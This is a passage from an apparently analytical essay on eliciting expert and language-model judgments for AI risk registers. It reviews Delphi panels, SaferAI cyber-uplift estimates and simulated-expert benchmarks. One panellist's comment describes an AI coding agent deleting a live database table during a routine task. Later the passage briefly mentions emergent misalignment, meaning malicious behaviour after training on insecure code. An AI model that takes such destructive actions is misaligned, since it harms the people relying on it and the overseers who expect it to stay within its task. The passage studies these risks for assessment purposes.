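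In a separate question, every panellist could pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity. The shared blind spot is partly a case of overreliance, so a company that looked only at the severity ranking might not look for it.

The researchers used all 24 risks from the MIT repository, partly because its makers had designed the list to be "collectively exhaustive". Neither the paper nor its supplements describe a question asking panellists what was missing from the list. Panellists who knew of a missing category had nowhere to score it, and those who knew of a new pathway could only adjust their rating for a heading as broad as "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone hacker's attacks. The researchers accepted such broad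 categories because finer ones would have overburdened panellists. That was reasonable for a study meant to set priorities, but the study is therefore not evidence that the list is complete.

### A risk with no place on the scale

The list included the welfare of AI systems, meaning the possibility that some of them could be harmed in a way that matters morally. But the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and not harm to AI systems. The researchers told panellists to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

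Panellists found this risk hard to rate, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. When asked who was responsible for dealing with it, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. One expert thought it almost certain that the risk was nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the total suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. The scale measured harm in deaths and dollars, so the expert had no good way to enter that opinion.

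AI welfare received low ratings, but the researchers left it out of their main charts and asked readers not to conclude that experts think it unimportant. A company's risk team might not notice the same problem in its own scoring, where a scenario can score low because the impact scale doesn't measure the harm involved. If the scale covers only deaths, money and downtime, a scenario in which customers slowly lose the ability to do their jobs without AI will score close to zero. Panellists should be able to mark a scenario as "doesn't fit this scale", and the facilitator should keep those answers separate from the low scores.

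### What panellists wrote in the comment boxes

In the MIT–Queensland study, omitted scenarios were most likely to appear in the comments panellists wrote to explain their ratings. One panellist wrote that many developers simply switch on their cloud platform's built-in bias detection and trust it to work. This suggests a useful failure scenario in which the platform's detector misses one type of bias, hundreds of companies rely on it, and each company's register lists it as a safeguard.

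Another panellist described an AI coding agent that deletes a table from a live database during a routine task, then imagined the same thing happening to a government's airline passenger records. A third combined several categories in a scenario where a few AI companies gather most of the world's data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

The organisers collected these comments as reasons for scores and did not turn them into new items for the panel to rate. For the supplement, they chose three to five excerpts per risk, and their first criterion was that an excerpt should reflect a pattern across several experts. This is a sensible way to illustrate a panel's views, but it makes a scenario that only one person thought of less likely to be included. An auditor using the study to extend a register should therefore look for the remaining comments in its public data.

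One panellist suggested adding another type of affected person, somebody who is refused a loan because a bank uses a biased AI system, but the study's category of "affected stakeholder" seems to cover that person already. A facilitator could have settled this with one follow-up question.

A small change would have made the study better at finding omitted failures. At the end of the first round, the organisers could have asked every panellist for the most serious failure that did not fit anywhere on the list, merged the answers and added them to the second round. Even if only one panellist in ten had replied, they would have had about 27 suggestions.

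### An earlier survey with an "other" box

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five described scenarios and an "other" option for dangers not listed.

The respondents disagreed a lot about which scenario was most likely, with no clear favourite overall, and they gave "other" a substantial share. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett rightly responded by recommending more work on coming up with further scenarios.

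The share respondents gave to "other" shows that they did not think the list was complete, but not what they thought was missing. That share may also have been too small, as the mechanics' share for "all other problems" was in the fault-tree experiment. An organiser who includes an "other" box should ask anyone who gives it more than a few per cent to describe what they have in mind.

### SaferAI's panels on cyberattacks

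SaferAI has used much smaller panels and much more detailed scenarios. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The panel estimated the chance of one step, the group successfully creating the malware. The organisers put this chance at 25% without AI.

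The organisers then showed the experts five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had a language model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The experts had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers excluded the responses of two people who had misread the question.

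On average, the experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought that solving isolated exercises is weak evidence that a model can help with the messy work of building real malware.

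In the fourth exercise, three members of the more worried group began with estimates between 40% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60%. Two members of the other group began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. If SaferAI had convened only one group, it would have seen close agreement and had no sign that a second group would give different estimates.

One participant's first answer for the easiest exercise was 75%, while nobody else's was above 35%. After five minutes of discussion, the participant lowered it to 30%. The published table doesn't include a reason for either figure. The participant may have misread the question, but an organiser looking for omitted scenarios would want to know why the first answer was so high and why it changed.

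Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They listed types of attacker, target and attack, and removed most of the possible combinations before any panel met. They favoured attacks that had been common and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, those where AI would make little difference, and near-duplicates.

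These rules keep the work manageable, but they would remove many of the scenarios that a register is likely to lack. For example, the team treated hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic because they generally lack the ability, but AI might give it to them. The team did test a milder version of this possibility with some paired scenarios, in which the same type of attacker faced a small target in one and a large, better-defended target in the other.

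All nine scenarios are about what AI does for attackers. In the shared blind spot scenario, the defender's own AI models create the weakness, so none of the nine covers it, however carefully experts estimate the numbers. A company that borrows this method should list the combinations it rejects, with the reason for each, and let a panel challenge the rejections.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated ten quantities for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to give 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. The organisers dropped some quantities to reduce the load. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability for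 one quantity.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models in place of experts.

### Language models as panellists

SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. On the ransomware scenario, which had a human panel for comparison, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The gap in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which Murray and colleagues say could mean real agreement or a lack of variety.

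In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) turned this idea into a full Delphi procedure with no people on the panel. The organiser supplies the question and a summary of the evidence. A language model answers five times, each time as a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each answer includes an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A model also acts as facilitator, and the rounds run as they would with people.

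A human Delphi study of three rounds typically takes three to four months. This procedure is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

Lorenz and Fritz checked the accuracy of their simulated experts with three benchmarks that record how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the systems. The estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two frontier models they tested.

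| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error of the two models | Average error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

These good results come from a single round of answers without feedback, so they don't show that the Delphi rounds helped. The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable than their estimates, and contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

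When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Restoring the systems' names recovered most of the accuracy, so the models were evidently drawing on what they knew about those systems. That is a good way to estimate a success rate, but no such knowledge exists for a failure that nobody has described. On CyberGym, the errors were largest when the hidden system was better than all the others, so that the models had to extrapolate beyond the examples they were given.

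### Where simulated and human experts disagree

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In SaferAI's malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6. On one exercise, both models' estimates were much higher than the humans', at 51–61% against 30–39%. The human experts had noticed that this exercise took a long time because it was tedious rather than difficult. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

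The largest disagreements were about distant dates and quantities with no upper limit. In the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attacks diverged. In a study of sea-level rise, 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would contribute. For 2050 under strong warming, their median was 120 millimetres, while the models' medians were about 65. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody can yet say who is right about 2300, but disagreement between models at least suggests that an estimate is unreliable.

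The ransomware study also shows that simulated experts can share the same mistake. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but its wording was ambiguous. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. These eight spanned five professional roles and models from two competing companies. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

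Giving a model different roles added little variety to its estimates. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. A facilitator who wants a second opinion should therefore use another company's model, because a sixth role on the same model will probably produce estimates similar to those from the first five.

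### Language models as a source of scenarios

Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated experts ready-made questions, as SaferAI had done with its human experts, so they tested estimation but not discovery. Other researchers have started to use models earlier in the process. Lorenz and Fritz mention a 2025 project in which models helped to identify risks for a nuclear reactor, and a 2024 project in which models rated future scenarios. Those ratings correlated only moderately with people's and tended to be too positive, which would be a problem on a risk panel.

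*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model with human experts more directly. ChatGPT carried out STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. Its work was unreliable without human help, but with a carefully designed procedure it could outperform human experts. Current models are far stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023, so the comparison probably understates what a model could do today. However, the result may not carry over to AI companies, because engineers have written much less about how they fail than about how brakes fail.

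Language models are well suited to the laborious parts of a search. A panel has time for only some pairs of register entries, but a model can go through all of them in an afternoon. It can also apply every guideword to every procedure. Many of the scenarios it produces will be dull or impossible, so a person has to sort them, and this sorting becomes most of the work.

A model also has no job to lose. It won't soften a criticism because a senior colleague is on the panel, or leave out a failure because its own team caused it. This helps when people know about a problem in general terms but find it awkward to mention. But a model that has never seen the company can't raise the engineer's withheld concern, because it can't know that nobody reads the code any more. If managers were willing to give it the review records, it might notice that engineers approve most changes within seconds.

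Many AI companies would naturally use their own model, but its training may have made it reluctant to describe certain attacks or inclined to assume that the company's safeguards work. An outside facilitator should add models from other developers, including one she can run herself. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two models that anyone can download, did about as well as the frontier models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98.

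The most serious objection to a panel made up only of language models is that they are trained on much the same text. They will be good at recalling dangers that people have already written about, but several may miss the same unfamiliar one. It would therefore be unwise to rely on similar models to discover their shared blind spots.

Language models should add to a human panel's list of scenarios, not replace it. The facilitator should introduce them only after the panellists have written their own scenarios, since a long, fluent list from a model could discourage further thinking, just as an existing register can. She should also label the model's scenarios and exclude them when she uses the overlap between panellists to estimate how many scenarios are missing, because repeated answers from one model would make the list look nearly complete.

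Researchers could test discovery directly by using models whose training data ends before a surprising result was reported. GPT-5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 has one of January 2025, shortly before researchers reported emergent misalignment. They could ask both models to list everything that might go wrong when a company trains a model on insecure code, then check whether the lists include malicious behavior well beyond code. The prompt must not hint at the answer, and the researchers would have to make sure that no later training had revealed it. They should also ask the same question of people who haven't heard of the result, though AI researchers who qualify may now be hard to find.
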